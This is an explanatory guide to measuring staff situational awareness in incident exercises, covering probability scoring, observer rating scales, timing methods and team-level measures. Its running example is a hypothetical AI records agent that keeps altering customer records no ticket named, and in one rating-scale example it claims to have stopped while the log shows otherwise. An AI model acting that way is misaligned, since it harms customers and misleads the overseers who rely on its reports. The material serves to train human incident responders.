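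The study's results on mood depend less on the formula. Cadets who reported a more positive mood in the mornings expected to do better, and their predictions were less accurate. The researchers suggest that a good mood can make people less suspicious and less analytical. Cadets whose heartbeat varied more at rest judged their teams' prospects more accurately. The researchers used this variation as an indirect sign of activity in brain areas involved in self-monitoring. Some of these relationships may be due to chance, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons with data from 32 people. They call for the study to be repeated.

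Another study of Norwegian cadets, *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity*, recorded participants' confidence along with their answers. Of its 22 participants, those who viewed a network in three dimensions had better awareness and were generally more confident than those who used ordinary displays. They did worse only at recognising the layout of the network, and in that task they were not more confident. This suggests that confidence roughly followed accuracy, but only at the group level.

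### Probabilities over competing explanations

A confidence rating covers only the player's chosen answer. Someone who is 60% sure that an intruder stole the credential might give the remaining 40% to a planted instruction or to changed model behaviour, and each would lead them to look for different evidence. Organisers can find out which by asking players to divide 100% among all the explanations. Players who dislike percentages can distribute 20 counters, each worth 5%, among four boxes.

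An open question is better at the first freeze because a printed list can suggest answers. By minute 35, players have heard about the login and have usually started arguing about the cause, so a list gives away less.

The usual way to mark such answers is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each explanation, the marker takes the probability the player gave and subtracts 1 if the explanation is true or 0 if it is false. The score is the sum of the squares of these differences:

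Brier score = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability that the player gave to explanation k, and oₖ is 1 for the true explanation and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A player who gives 100% to the true explanation scores 0, and one who gives 100% to a false explanation scores 2. A player who knows nothing about the incident can score 0.75 by giving each of four explanations 25%, which makes 0.75 a useful benchmark.

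Suppose the scenario truth is changed behaviour. A player hears about the unusual login at minute 30 and assigns probabilities of 0.3 to a planted instruction, 0.6 to a stolen credential, 0.05 to changed behaviour and 0.05 to "other". After the supplier's news at minute 60, the player changes these to 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Explanation | Outcome | Probability after minute 30 | Squared difference | Probability after minute 60 | Squared difference |
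|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Stolen credential | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Changed behaviour | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 1 | **1.355** | 1 | **0.12** |

The first score is much worse than the 0.75 for equal probabilities, and two-thirds of it comes from the player giving the true explanation only 5%. The player may still have reasoned well, because the designers had included the login to mislead people. Whether scenario truth is the right standard in such a case is a separate question. The second score is far better than 0.75, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the player's view improved between the freezes.

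The score uses squares so that players get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a player believes the first set of probabilities. Reporting them honestly gives an expected score of 1 − (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.545. Claiming to be 100% sure of a stolen credential would score 0 with a probability of 0.6 and 2 with a probability of 0.4, for an expected score of 0.8. Pretending to have no idea would score 0.75. If organisers instead awarded the probability that a player gave to the truth, players would gain by exaggerating, because this player could expect 0.6 points for claiming certainty and only 0.455 for being honest.

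Reporting honest probabilities gives the best score only on average. In a single exercise, a player who says after minute 60 that they are 100% sure the behaviour has changed, and turns out to be right, scores a perfect 0 and beats the player who scored 0.12. The evidence did not justify certainty, so the more confident player may have been reckless and lucky.

Organisers who compare their results with published ones need to check which version of the score the researchers used. For questions with two possible outcomes, many researchers square the error for only one of the two probabilities, which halves the score, so a 50% answer gets 0.25 instead of 0.5.

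The average score in this two-outcome version equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of correct answers. McAnally and colleagues report calibration, measured as an error so that lower is better, and resolution, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

Two hypothetical players each answer 100 questions and get 71 right. The first gives a confidence of 71% every time. The second gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 52% for the other 50, of which 26 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of about 0.21 and the second about 0.17, where lower is better. The second player is also much more useful in an incident, because colleagues can tell from the confidence ratings which facts they still need to check.

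### What a dozen players can show

If each of the 12 players in the records-agent exercise gives probabilities for the cause at the last three freezes, the organisers will have 36 sets of probabilities about a single event. These cannot show whether explanations that the players call 70% likely are true 70% of the time. If every player gives a probability of 70% to changed behaviour, which is the true cause, they will all look somewhat underconfident. They would all look badly overconfident if the designers had kept the evidence the same but made the stolen credential the true cause.

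The factual probes are a better basis for measuring calibration because there are more of them. Six probes at each of four freezes make 24 answers per player, just above the 20 that Edgar and colleagues treat as "the absolute minimum", because a handful of answers can swing the result when there are fewer. Even with 24 answers, a player who gets 17 right has an accuracy of 71%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. If that player was 85% confident on average, the apparent overconfidence of 14 points could easily be due to chance. With 100 answers, as in the 2003 military experiment, the margin would be about 9 points.

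Sorting a player's answers by confidence leaves even fewer answers in each group. Perhaps six of the 24 answers came with 90% confidence. A perfectly calibrated player would get two or more of those six wrong about 11% of the time, so among 12 such players, at least one would probably do so by luck. An organisation should not use one afternoon's results to tell an engineer that they are overconfident, let alone put it in a performance review.

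Combining all the players gives 288 answers, but to only 24 questions. If three questions are so misleading that nobody gets them right, the group can score at most 87.5%, and adding more players would not help. Players who have spent an hour talking to each other also tend to make the same mistakes.

Organisers can still see large errors and changes of mind with only a dozen players. If nine of the 12 are at least 90% sure at minute 50 that the changes have stopped, but the log shows the changes are continuing, the organisers have learned something important about the group without calculating anyone's calibration. They can also compare each player's probabilities before and after the supplier's news. If ten players raise their probability of changed behaviour and two leave theirs the same, the discussion afterwards can start with why those two didn't move. They may have missed the message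 or had a good reason to doubt the supplier.

To measure how well calibrated staff are about causes, an organisation needs many incidents with different causes. It could collect these slowly by changing the cause from one exercise to the next and recording every player's probabilities. A quicker way is to give staff 30 or 40 short written cases, each with a page of evidence and a known cause, and ask for probabilities on each. This would show how often staff are right when they say "70%", which would help colleagues interpret that figure in the next exercise, but it would not show what staff notice under pressure.

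## Observer ratings, reports and response times

Questions interrupt players and can point them towards facts they had missed. Organisers can avoid both problems by inferring awareness from what players say, write and do anyway. But a player's behaviour depends on more than what they believe, so these measures need careful interpretation.

### What observers watch for

A behavioural marker is an observable action that people with good awareness are more likely to take. In the records-agent exercise, asking whether the agent is still changing records would be a marker of perception, and warning colleagues that the odd login might be a coincidence would be one of comprehension.

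The Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS) has 28 items for rating leaders of small infantry units. The behaviours rated include asking squad leaders for information, passing key facts to the commander and following up on unusual events. An experienced soldier watches one leader throughout a mission, then rates the leader on each item from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) or marks the item as not applicable. The last item is an overall rating of the leader's awareness.

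In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, Matthews and Beal (2002) tried SABARS on 16 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each platoon attacked a fortified command post and then secured a village where two enemy soldiers were posing as civilians. The ten observers needed about five minutes per form and found it easy to use, but they left many items unrated. None of the 28 items distinguished platoon leaders from squad leaders, although the researchers had expected platoon leaders to be more aware because of their broader view of the mission.

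The overall awareness rating accounted for half the variation in ratings of the cadets' overall performance as leaders. However, the same observer gave both ratings, and one who was impressed by a cadet may have marked both generously. Matthews and Beal also point out that SABARS rates only outward actions that make good awareness more likely. A leader may ask for reports because the manual requires it and then misunderstand them.

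### Training observers and checking their agreement

Matthews and Beal recommend training observers on the scale beforehand and checking that its items fit the scenario. One way to train them is to have them rate the same recorded exercise separately and then discuss where they differed. Descriptions of what each score looks like also help. Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, present scales of this kind, called behaviourally anchored rating scales, as a way to assess how military personnel handle complex decisions. For the records-agent exercise, an item on checking the agent's own statements might look like this:

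| Score | What the observer sees when the agent reports that it has stopped changing records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The player passes the statement on as fact |
| 3 | The player asks whether anyone has checked the log, but drops the matter when nobody answers |
| 5 | The player gets someone to check the log and tells the group what it shows |

Each cadet had only one observer, so Matthews and Beal could not check whether two observers would have agreed. In *Development and Evaluation of Communication-Based Measures of Situation Awareness*, Evans and Christ (2003) checked this for observers who listened to soldiers' radio conversations. Four retired soldiers first wrote 318 examples of what leaders with outstanding, typical or poor awareness might say or do on the radio. Another 24 people judged the examples, and the researchers kept the 60 with the most agreement.

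The judges found poor awareness much easier to recognise than outstanding awareness. Most of them agreed with the writers on 105 of the 117 examples of poor awareness, but on only 28 of the 120 examples of outstanding awareness. They considered most of the rest typical. Observers of an AI incident exercise may likewise agree more readily that a player has lost track of the incident than that a player has understood it unusually well.

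Two observers then listened to seven squad leaders on six missions each. During a mission, they counted how often each of the 60 behaviours occurred. Afterwards, they rated on a seven-point scale how likely the leader was to show each behaviour in future. In 97.5% of cases their counts differed by at most one, and in 84.4% their ratings differed by at most one point.

These figures look better than they are. Two people who chose numbers from one to seven at random would come within one point of each other 39% of the time. If a behaviour rarely occurs, two observers will also agree most of the time just by recording nothing. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

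κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers divide an exercise into five-minute periods, and each marks a behaviour as present in 10% of them. They would agree in 82% of periods by chance alone (0.1² + 0.9²). If they agree in 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement is therefore much weaker than the 90% figure suggests.

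High agreement between observers would not prove that they were measuring awareness. In Evans and Christ's trials, leaders' average scores were highest when all squad members could transmit freely, although the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that the reason may be that there was more radio traffic to hear. In an AI incident exercise, a talkative lawyer could outscore a quiet engineer who understands the fault better.

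Observers who know the scenario truth may also hear "something's off with the model" as a correct diagnosis when the player was only complaining. It is safer for observers to write down the player's exact words and the time. Someone who does not know the cause should then classify the remarks before the organisers compare them with the scenario truth.

### The PERCY assessment guide

PERCY (Performance and Response to Cyber Crises), a guide for observers, covers situations much closer to an AI incident. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 exercises for French local authorities, hospitals, care homes, fire services and companies with little experience of cyber crises. In the latest version, which lasts about seven hours, IT staff fight an attack on a simulated network while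 managers deal with its effects on the organisation. Observers use PERCY to assess both groups.

Many of PERCY's criteria concern the response, such as whether participants activate a crisis unit or ask for evidence to be preserved. Others concern awareness and fit Endsley's three levels fairly well:

| What PERCY expects participants to do | Level | What an observer might hear in the records-agent exercise |
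|---|---|---|
| Identify one or more anomalies | Perception | "It has changed 40 records that no ticket named" |
| Identify and describe the incident behind the anomalies | Comprehension | "I think the model has changed, not the person using it" |
| Determine which activities and data the incident affects | Comprehension | "Those are delivery addresses, so parcels may go astray" |
| State hypotheses about how the incident may evolve | Projection | "It will carry on even if we replace the credential" |
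| Project its impact in the short and medium term | Projection | "By tomorrow, hundreds of customers will have wrong details" |

The criterion on hypotheses also covers the reasons for the attack and the attacker's intentions, which belong under comprehension. A version for AI incidents would need to allow for incidents without an attacker. PERCY's wording also lets a team meet the criterion by stating any hypothesis, even a wrong one. To measure awareness, observers therefore need to write down the hypothesis and who proposed it, so that the organisers can compare it with what happened in the scenario.

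PERCY mainly helps the organisers adapt the exercise while it is running. If a team seems weak at something, the facilitators send the team injects that progress from subtle cues to a clear indication of the problem. If the team still struggles, they pause the exercise for up to 15 minutes to explain how to tackle such problems. This may be good teaching, but it makes scores hard to compare. One team may spot an anomaly from a line in a log and another only after a phone call, yet both meet the criterion. Observers should therefore record which hints each team received before it met the criterion.

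Nobody has yet validated PERCY as a measure. Parenthoën and colleagues plan to ask outside experts how well each action represents its objective, check whether different observers give the same ratings, and test whether the guide distinguishes experts from non-experts. They also plan to examine whether the ratings correlate with stress, workload and situational awareness. They report that six exercises with the current protocol succeeded, which shows that the format is workable but does not show that PERCY ratings reflect what participants understood.

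### The five-timestamp method

In large technical exercises, observers often see only people typing. Maennel (2017), in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, therefore proposed recording five times for each attack:

| Timestamp | Event | What the time since the previous event shows |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The attackers start | – |
| t2 | They compromise the system | How long the defences held |
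| t3 | The defenders detect the attack | How long the compromise went unnoticed |
| t4 | The defenders begin to counter it | How long they took to set priorities and assign the work |
| t5 | They restore the service | How long the repair took |

The time from t2 to t3 comes closest to measuring perception. It can be negative, because defenders sometimes detect attackers before they have broken in. The time from t3 to t4 may include working out what the attack means, but it also depends on leadership and how busy the team is.

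The attackers' records and the exercise's scoring system supply most of the times. For t3 and t4, Maennel proposed using the network traffic between the defenders' computers and the machine under attack. This traffic shows when someone starts working on that machine, so nobody would have to ask the defenders.

Maennel tried the method at Locked Shields 2017, a two-day exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia ran for 19 defending teams. The attackers tried to take over an airport's fuelling station and spill its fuel. A technical fault prevented the organisers from recording the traffic, so the teams had to report their own times and the most original part of the method went untested.

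The self-reports proved unreliable. The scoring system showed one team's fuel spilling from 07:40 to 07:44, but the team reported first noticing suspicious activity at 09:00. Maennel concludes that someone on the team must have stopped the first spill and that the information did not reach whoever wrote the report. If so, the report measured the team's internal communication more than what its members noticed.

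The same team's second spill lasted almost seven minutes. By the end of the exercise, the team was stopping spills in as little as seven seconds, even though the attackers had used different methods. The defenders may have learned to recognise the attack, or they may just have assigned someone to watch the fuel pumps, which would improve perception of that one problem without improving comprehension.

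Maennel cites measurements from Cyber Shield 2015, another cyber defence exercise, in which teams that took 20 minutes or more to classify an incident were more accurate than faster teams. A scoring system that rewards speed could therefore lead staff to settle on an explanation too early.

The method could work in a simulation version of the records-agent exercise. Players learn about the first 40 changes at minute 0, so only later changes are worth timing. If security replaces the credential at minute 40, the agent alters another record at minute 42, and an engineer mentions the change at minute 46, the detection time is four minutes. Running some exercises without freezes would give cleaner detection times, because a question about new changes could prompt players to discover them.

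A log may show that the engineer opened the right file at minute 44, but not that they noticed the new change. Salmon and colleagues raise the same problem with eye trackers, because people can look straight at something without perceiving it.

### Comparing defenders' reports with attackers' reports

Staff already write reports during real incidents, so marking the reports they write in an exercise adds little to their work. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposes marking reports automatically in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. The attackers record their objective, techniques, target, start time and outcome. The defenders record which techniques and target they think the attackers chose, when and how they detected the attack, and how they responded.

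Software then turns both reports into diagrams, with the attacker's goal at the top and the techniques and countermeasures branching from it. It compares the diagrams and produces four scores:

- Comprehension, for identifying the attackers' techniques and strategy.
- Defence, for knowing how to respond.
- Implementation, for carrying out the chosen countermeasures.
- Responsiveness, for the time between the start of the attack and its detection.

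A defender who names the wrong technique can still earn partial credit if a public database of attack patterns places it close to the right one. Bianchi and colleagues average the scores into a final one, but the comprehension score alone is a more useful measure of awareness. They have not reported a trial, so it is unclear how well the scores would match what defenders understood.

The attackers' report works like a scoring key. The records-agent exercise has no attacker, so the control team would have to write the key. The categories would also need to change, because the catalogue of attackers' techniques that the scheme relies on has no entry for a model that changed without an attack.

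Partial credit would be harder still, because the designers would have to decide which similarities between causes mattered for the players' decisions. A stolen credential and a planted instruction are similar because both are misuse. But a player who suspected either a planted instruction or changed model behaviour would examine how the agent responds to its inputs, while one who suspected a stolen credential would look for an intruder.

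A report also shows only what its writer chose to include. A company's lawyer may remove an engineer's suspicion about the model from a draft because nobody has confirmed it. The final report would then understate what the engineer was aware of, so evaluators should keep the drafts and note who changed what.

### What ENISA asks evaluators to record

Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026) give general advice on evaluation in *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, which the EU's cybersecurity agency published in February 2026. They ask observers to document participants' actions, decisions and communications and compare them with established procedures and expected responses. They also say organisers should log critical events, players' responses and every inject, including improvised ones, with precise times.

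For each objective, evaluators choose what to measure, how to measure it and where the data will come from. In an example about a deceptive email, they measure the time from sending the email to the first report from a participant, and whether that report correctly identifies the sender and the malicious link. Both measures mainly concern perception. The time to the first report describes only the quickest participant, so it could be short even if everyone else had clicked the link.

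Zacharis and colleagues recommend a standardised checklist for observers, who should be "influencing nothing" even when players make mistakes. This is hard in a small meeting room, where a player who sees an observer start writing may guess that the last remark was important. Salmon and colleagues also warn that the mere presence of observers may change how people behave.

### When actions and awareness diverge

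The main objection to all these measures is that someone can perform well with poor awareness, or the reverse. Salmon and colleagues give the examples of an expert who performs acceptably despite inadequate awareness and a novice who understands the situation well but lacks the experience to handle it.

Response time can be a misleading measure of situational awareness because a team can act quickly while misunderstanding the incident. In the records-agent exercise, a hypothetical team hears about the unusual login at minute 30, wrongly decides that an intruder is using the agent and shuts it down at minute 33. The quick shutdown limits the further harm to about 11 altered records.

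The other team replaces the credential at minute 40 and sees in the log that the changes are continuing. By minute 48 its members think changed model behaviour is the most likely explanation and want to shut the agent down. Only the head of customer service can authorise this, and the control team, which plays that role, does not answer the phone until minute 75. By then the agent has altered about 25 more records.

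Ranking the teams by time to shutdown, or by the number of altered records, would put the less aware team first. It would also hide that the second team's organisation needs to fix its rule about who can authorise a shutdown, and that more training in reading logs would not help.

Organisers can reduce this problem by continuing the scenario after the first correct action. The team that suspects an intruder will probably replace the credential and restart the agent, and the changes will then resume. The other team is more likely to keep the agent off or ask the supplier for the previous model.

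Observers should also record attempts to act. The second team's request for permission at minute 48 shows that the team wants the agent off, even though nothing changes in the system for another 27 minutes. An observer who writes down the reason for the request learns more. "Switch it off, it's still changing records with the new credential" is much better evidence of awareness than "Switch it off, just in case".

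### Who noticed first, and when the group changed its mind

Observers can also help to show how players' explanations change between freezes. A useful log might contain entries like these:

| Minute | Player | What the player says or does |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Security analyst | Tells the group that someone has stolen the credential |
| 46 | Engineer | Says that the changes have continued since security replaced it |
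| 47 | Security analyst | Keeps searching for an intruder |
| 58 | Incident lead | Repeats the engineer's point, and the group discusses it for the first time |
| 63 | Security analyst | Calls off the search and asks the supplier for the previous model |

The engineer was the first to mention the continuing changes, but the group ignored the remark for 12 minutes. The whole team's response time would not distinguish this from a case where nobody had looked at the log. The two teams would need different training, the first in listening and the second in checking the log. Email and chat records can include messages that observers in the room could not hear.

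The organisers can also use the log to estimate when the analyst dropped the wrong explanation. Calling off the search is better evidence of this than silence, since people often stop arguing for a view they still hold. If the analyst gave a stolen credential a probability of 70% at the minute 50 freeze and 10% at minute 65, the log helps to explain the change, because it shows that the analyst kept searching after the engineer's remark and stopped only after the group discussion and the supplier's news at minute 60. The organisers can ask afterwards which of these changed the analyst's mind.

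Like RAND's notetakers, observers will miss much of what quiet players think. The engineer may have noticed the new changes at minute 43 but hesitated to contradict a senior colleague, so the first person to speak in the log may not have been the first to notice. One observer also cannot follow every conversation among 12 players, but three or four could each follow a few players and use a recording to check the order of events later.

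## Awareness across a team

In the earlier example, one engineer noticed, 12 minutes before the group discussed it, that the records agent was still changing records. At the minute 50 freeze, that engineer would answer the question about new changes correctly, and most of the others would not. Whether the team was aware depends on how the evaluators define team awareness, and researchers use three different definitions.

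### Team, shared and distributed awareness

Team awareness is the degree to which each member knows what they need to know for their own role. In a resuscitation team, the nurse, doctor and respiratory therapist each have to follow different things. To measure team awareness, an evaluator writes separate probes for each role.

Shared awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same correct understanding of what they all need to know. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016) ties it to "a defined set of shared information requirements". An evaluator therefore has to decide which facts belong to that set before comparing team members' answers.

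Distributed awareness is a property of the whole system of people and tools. To measure it, an evaluator traces where each piece of information was, who could access it, and whether it reached someone who could act on it in time.

At minute 50 of the records-agent exercise, the four roles might need to know the following:

| Question | Engineering | Security | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
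| Is the agent still changing records? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which accounts can the agent still use? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| By when must the company report the incident? | No | No | Yes | No |
| What has the company told customers so far? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The evaluator measures team awareness by asking each role the questions marked "yes" in its column, and shared awareness across the whole team by comparing everyone's answers to the top question, the only one all four roles need. Answers to the account and customer questions can show whether two roles share an understanding. To measure distributed awareness, the evaluator finds out where the answer to each question was, such as in the access log or a lawyer's notes, and who looked there.

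Researchers do not use the terms "shared" and "team" situational awareness consistently. *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context* (Al-Moteri, Alfuraydi and colleagues, 2022) found that emergency medicine researchers seldom write "shared" and usually write "team", whichever they are measuring. Anyone comparing published scores should check what the researchers asked and how they combined the answers.

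### The dispute over distributed awareness

*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) presents the distributed view as an alternative to locating awareness in individuals. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* contrasts three positions. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds, so a team's awareness is the sum of its members'. Engineers place it in the objects people use, such as displays. Specialists in systems ergonomics, who study people and their equipment together, place it in the interaction between people and equipment.

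The best argument for the distributed view is that teams often handle situations that no member holds in mind. In 1995 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how airline crews manage their speeds on the approach to landing. They look up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight and set small markers at those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. Then they only have to compare the needle with the markers. If a researcher blanked the dial and asked for the speeds, the pilots might answer badly even though the crew was managing them well.

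The distributed view also changes where investigators look for the cause of a failure. *Broken components versus broken systems* argues that systems, rather than people, lose awareness. In the records-agent exercise, probes at minute 35 would show that none of the 12 players knew about the supplier's update. It would be more useful to learn that nobody had phoned the supplier, or that the contract did not require the supplier to announce updates.

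The best argument against the distributed view is that data is not awareness. A log can contain every new change, but it cannot understand the changes or forecast the next one, and the agent will keep altering records until a person reads the log. If logged data counted as awareness, a company with good logging would seem to be aware of break-ins that none of its staff had noticed for months. Endsley reviewed the distributed view in her 2015 reply to her critics. She had also defined team awareness twenty years earlier, so her theory was never confined to a single pilot.

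Defenders of the distributed view can reply that they examine whether information reaches the right person, not just whether it exists somewhere. The two sides then nearly agree about what went wrong in the records-agent exercise, and differ mainly over whether to call it a loss of awareness. Endsley's approach is the better starting point for an organisation that wants to know what its staff understood, because it produces answers that can be marked. Tracing the information is then a good way to find out why an answer was wrong.

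The usual tool for that tracing is Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST). As *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* explains, analysts draw one network of the tasks, another of who communicates with whom, and a third of the information people use and pass on. Researchers have applied EAST in naval warfare, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services. For the records-agent exercise, the information network might show how the engineer's discovery travelled from the log to the incident lead, but someone would still have to judge whether 12 minutes was too long.

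*Team Cognition as Interaction* argues that a team's thinking consists of its members' interactions and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team. An organisation could try this by adding an inject in which the control team tells only the engineers that some of the altered records contain medical details. This fact matters mostly to the lawyers, and the control team would time how long it takes to reach them. That time would measure the team as a whole, because it depends on the engineers seeing that the fact matters to someone else and on the lawyers listening.

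### Agreement and accuracy need separate scores

Saner (2009) writes that people who work as a team need "an accurate common understanding of the situation". An understanding can be common without being accurate, so evaluators have to check both. A simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs who give the same answer. Four roles make six pairs. Suppose each role names the most likely cause at minute 65, when the supplier has reported its update and the scenario truth is changed model behaviour:

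| Answers at minute 65 | Pairs that agree | Roles that are right | Pairs that agree and are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four blame a stolen credential | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All four blame changed behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two blame changed behaviour and two a stolen credential | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Each role blames a different explanation | 0% | 25% | 0% |

If all four roles wrongly blame the stolen credential, the team scores 100% for agreement and 0% for accuracy. An evaluator who scored only agreement could not distinguish this team from one that had the right answer. The team may also be in more danger than the evenly split team, where somebody will probably want to check the log to settle the argument. The last column comes closest to measuring shared awareness, but it is 0% both for a team that agrees on a wrong answer and for one in which everybody disagrees. These teams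 need different help, so evaluators should report all three figures.

Balkan (2025), in *Building Task Teams for Incident Response*, a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology, scored similarity and accuracy separately in a tabletop exercise with two teams. The members of each team knew one another but did not usually handle incidents together. Each team worked through one scenario before a short training session and another after it. One team spent 15 minutes learning about each other's roles and agreeing on a strategy, while the other had ordinary security training. Balkan measured similarity with rating scales and with software that compares the meaning of the members' written reports. He measured accuracy by comparing the reports with checklists that experts had drawn up.

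The training produced no statistically significant improvement in either measure. With only one team in each condition, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Ratings from software that compares statements also need checking, because it can rate opposite diagnoses, such as "an intruder used the credential" and "no intruder used the credential", as similar.

Another way to measure agreement is to ask about priorities. Berggren, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The shared priorities measure as a way of assessing team strategic awareness*, tested a measure in which team members rank items they have written themselves, and compared trained with untrained teams on a problem-solving task. This would suit a tabletop exercise, where each player could write down what matters most in the next hour and then rank the combined list. But the ranking has no scoring key, so all four roles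 could agree perfectly that "find the intruder" comes first even if something else were more urgent.

When an exercise can't be paused, evaluators can try to assess the accuracy of a team's awareness afterwards. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues developed a technique that scores this accuracy in air combat, using structured interviews after the task. The interviews don't interrupt the task, but hindsight can distort the answers.

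### Why averages mislead

Averaging individual scores is the easiest way to get a team score, but the average doesn't show who knew what. Suppose each of the four roles answers four probes about its own job. In one team, every role gets three right. In another, engineering, security and legal get all four right and communications gets none. Both teams average 75%, but communications in the second team is about to wrongly tell 40 customers that hackers have changed their records.

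Averaging across players instead of roles makes this worse. If only one of the 12 players represents communications, a score of zero for that player lowers the team's average by only about eight percentage points.

An average can also make a team look worse than it is. If only one engineer among 12 players knows which model version handled the first altered record, the team scores 8% on that probe, although it may be enough for one engineer to know. A simple remedy is to score the grid of roles and questions cell by cell, leaving out the cells marked "no", and to report any question that nobody who needed to know could answer.

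The hospital review by Al-Moteri and colleagues shows little agreement among researchers on how to measure team awareness. Their search returned 3,519 studies, of which only eight measured shared or team awareness in hospital emergencies. Five used SAGAT-style questions and three relied on trained observers.

| Method | Number of studies | How the researchers calculated the team's score |
|---|---|---|
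| Questions | 2 | Analysed how far members' answers agreed |
| Questions | 3 | Averaged members' individual scores |
| Observers | 3 | Averaged the observers' ratings |

One of the two agreement studies was Coolen and colleagues' simulation of emergencies on a children's ward. The other measured only projection, at the end of the scenario, on the grounds that looking ahead matters most when events move fast.

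Al-Moteri and colleagues conclude that there is no standard way to calculate a score. They consider SAGAT in its present form reliable only for measuring what each member knows individually. To measure shared awareness, they recommend adding probes about facts that everyone needs and comparing answers across the team. They are also wary of observer ratings, partly because observers need expert knowledge of the work.

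Several of the eight studies found a link between awareness and performance, but one of the observer studies found none. These results are hard to combine because studies that scored agreement measured something different from studies that averaged individual scores. Only one of the eight was a randomised trial of an intervention to improve awareness. Al-Moteri and colleagues say that so few studies cannot support a firm claim about performance.

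### The US Army staff exercise

Buchler and colleagues tested the assumption, behind much military spending on networks, that staff who share more information understand the situation better. They used a two-week exercise run by the Mission Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The main participants were the headquarters staff of a US division (46 people), a US brigade (21) and a British brigade (23), which took part from Warminster in England. Other units brought the total to 213. The problems the staff had to deal with included roadside bombs, demonstrations and the protection of polling stations.

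The exercise stopped twice a day at fixed times, and a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on the screen of everyone in the three headquarters. Each questionnaire had about eight questions on average, from a pool of 33. One was "Do you currently have troops in contact?" and another was about what kind of target the enemy would attack in the next two hours. Everyone got the same questions, but the right answers depended on events in each headquarters' area. Experts controlling the scenario helped set the scoring key, and blank answers counted as wrong.

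The computers also recorded the sender, recipient and time of 19,168 emails among the 213 people. If one person emailing another at least once counts as a link, 31% of the staff accounted for 80% of outgoing links and 44% for 80% of incoming links. The researchers also had records of 3,191 telephone calls, but these were too sparse for the statistical analysis.

That analysis covered 89 people from the three headquarters and treated each week separately. It used an exponential random graph model, which estimates how the odds of a link between two people depend on their characteristics and on the other links in the network. For a link from person i to person j, the part that concerns awareness is:

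log-odds of a link = a·sᵢ + b·sⱼ + c·|sᵢ − sⱼ| + other terms

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the awareness scores of the sender and the recipient. The other terms cover whether the two have the same function, such as intelligence or supply, how many messages each sends and receives, whether the recipient also writes to the sender, and how many contacts they share. The estimates were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

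| Coefficient | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, sender's awareness | 0.08 (0.33) | −0.99 (0.34) |
| b, recipient's awareness | 0.16 (0.38) | 1.06 (0.40) |
| c, difference between them | −0.16 (0.31) | −1.35 (0.33) |

In week 1, awareness had no detectable relationship with who emailed whom. In week 2, staff with higher awareness tended to write to fewer people and hear from more, and people with similar scores tended to write to each other. All three of these relationships were statistically significant.

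People who emailed more different colleagues tended to have lower awareness, after controlling for the number of messages they sent. Someone who sent one email each to 60 people would fit this pattern, but someone who sent 200 emails to three colleagues would not. Buchler and colleagues summarise the finding less exactly, as a link between more email output and lower awareness.

The paper does not give the scale of the awareness scores. If they run from 0 to 1, as the share of correct answers would, someone who scores 20 percentage points higher has 18% lower odds of writing to any given colleague and 24% higher odds of hearing from one, leaving aside the effect of the difference between the two people's scores. Other influences were much stronger. The odds of one person writing to another were three times as high if they had the same function, and eight times as high if the recipient also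 wrote to the sender.

The three awareness coefficients are easier to understand together. On the same assumption about the scale, they imply these odds for week 2, relative to a link between two people who both score 40%:

| Sender's score | Recipient's score | Relative odds of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.03 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.39 |

Buchler and colleagues do not present this calculation, but it follows from their coefficients, and the pattern would be the same on any other scale. Three of the four kinds of link are about equally likely, and the fourth, email from people who understood the situation to people who did not, is less likely. If the pattern is real, the organisation's problem was more that staff seldom shared knowledge with those who lacked it than that some staff wrote to too many people.

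Writing emails may lower awareness by taking attention away from events, but these findings don't show that it does. People may also have written to many colleagues because they were working hard on one problem and had stopped following the rest. Or staff who had lost track may have written to more people to ask what was going on, and those known to be well informed would then have received more questions. Buchler and colleagues raise all these possibilities but could not choose between them because they did not have the content of the emails.

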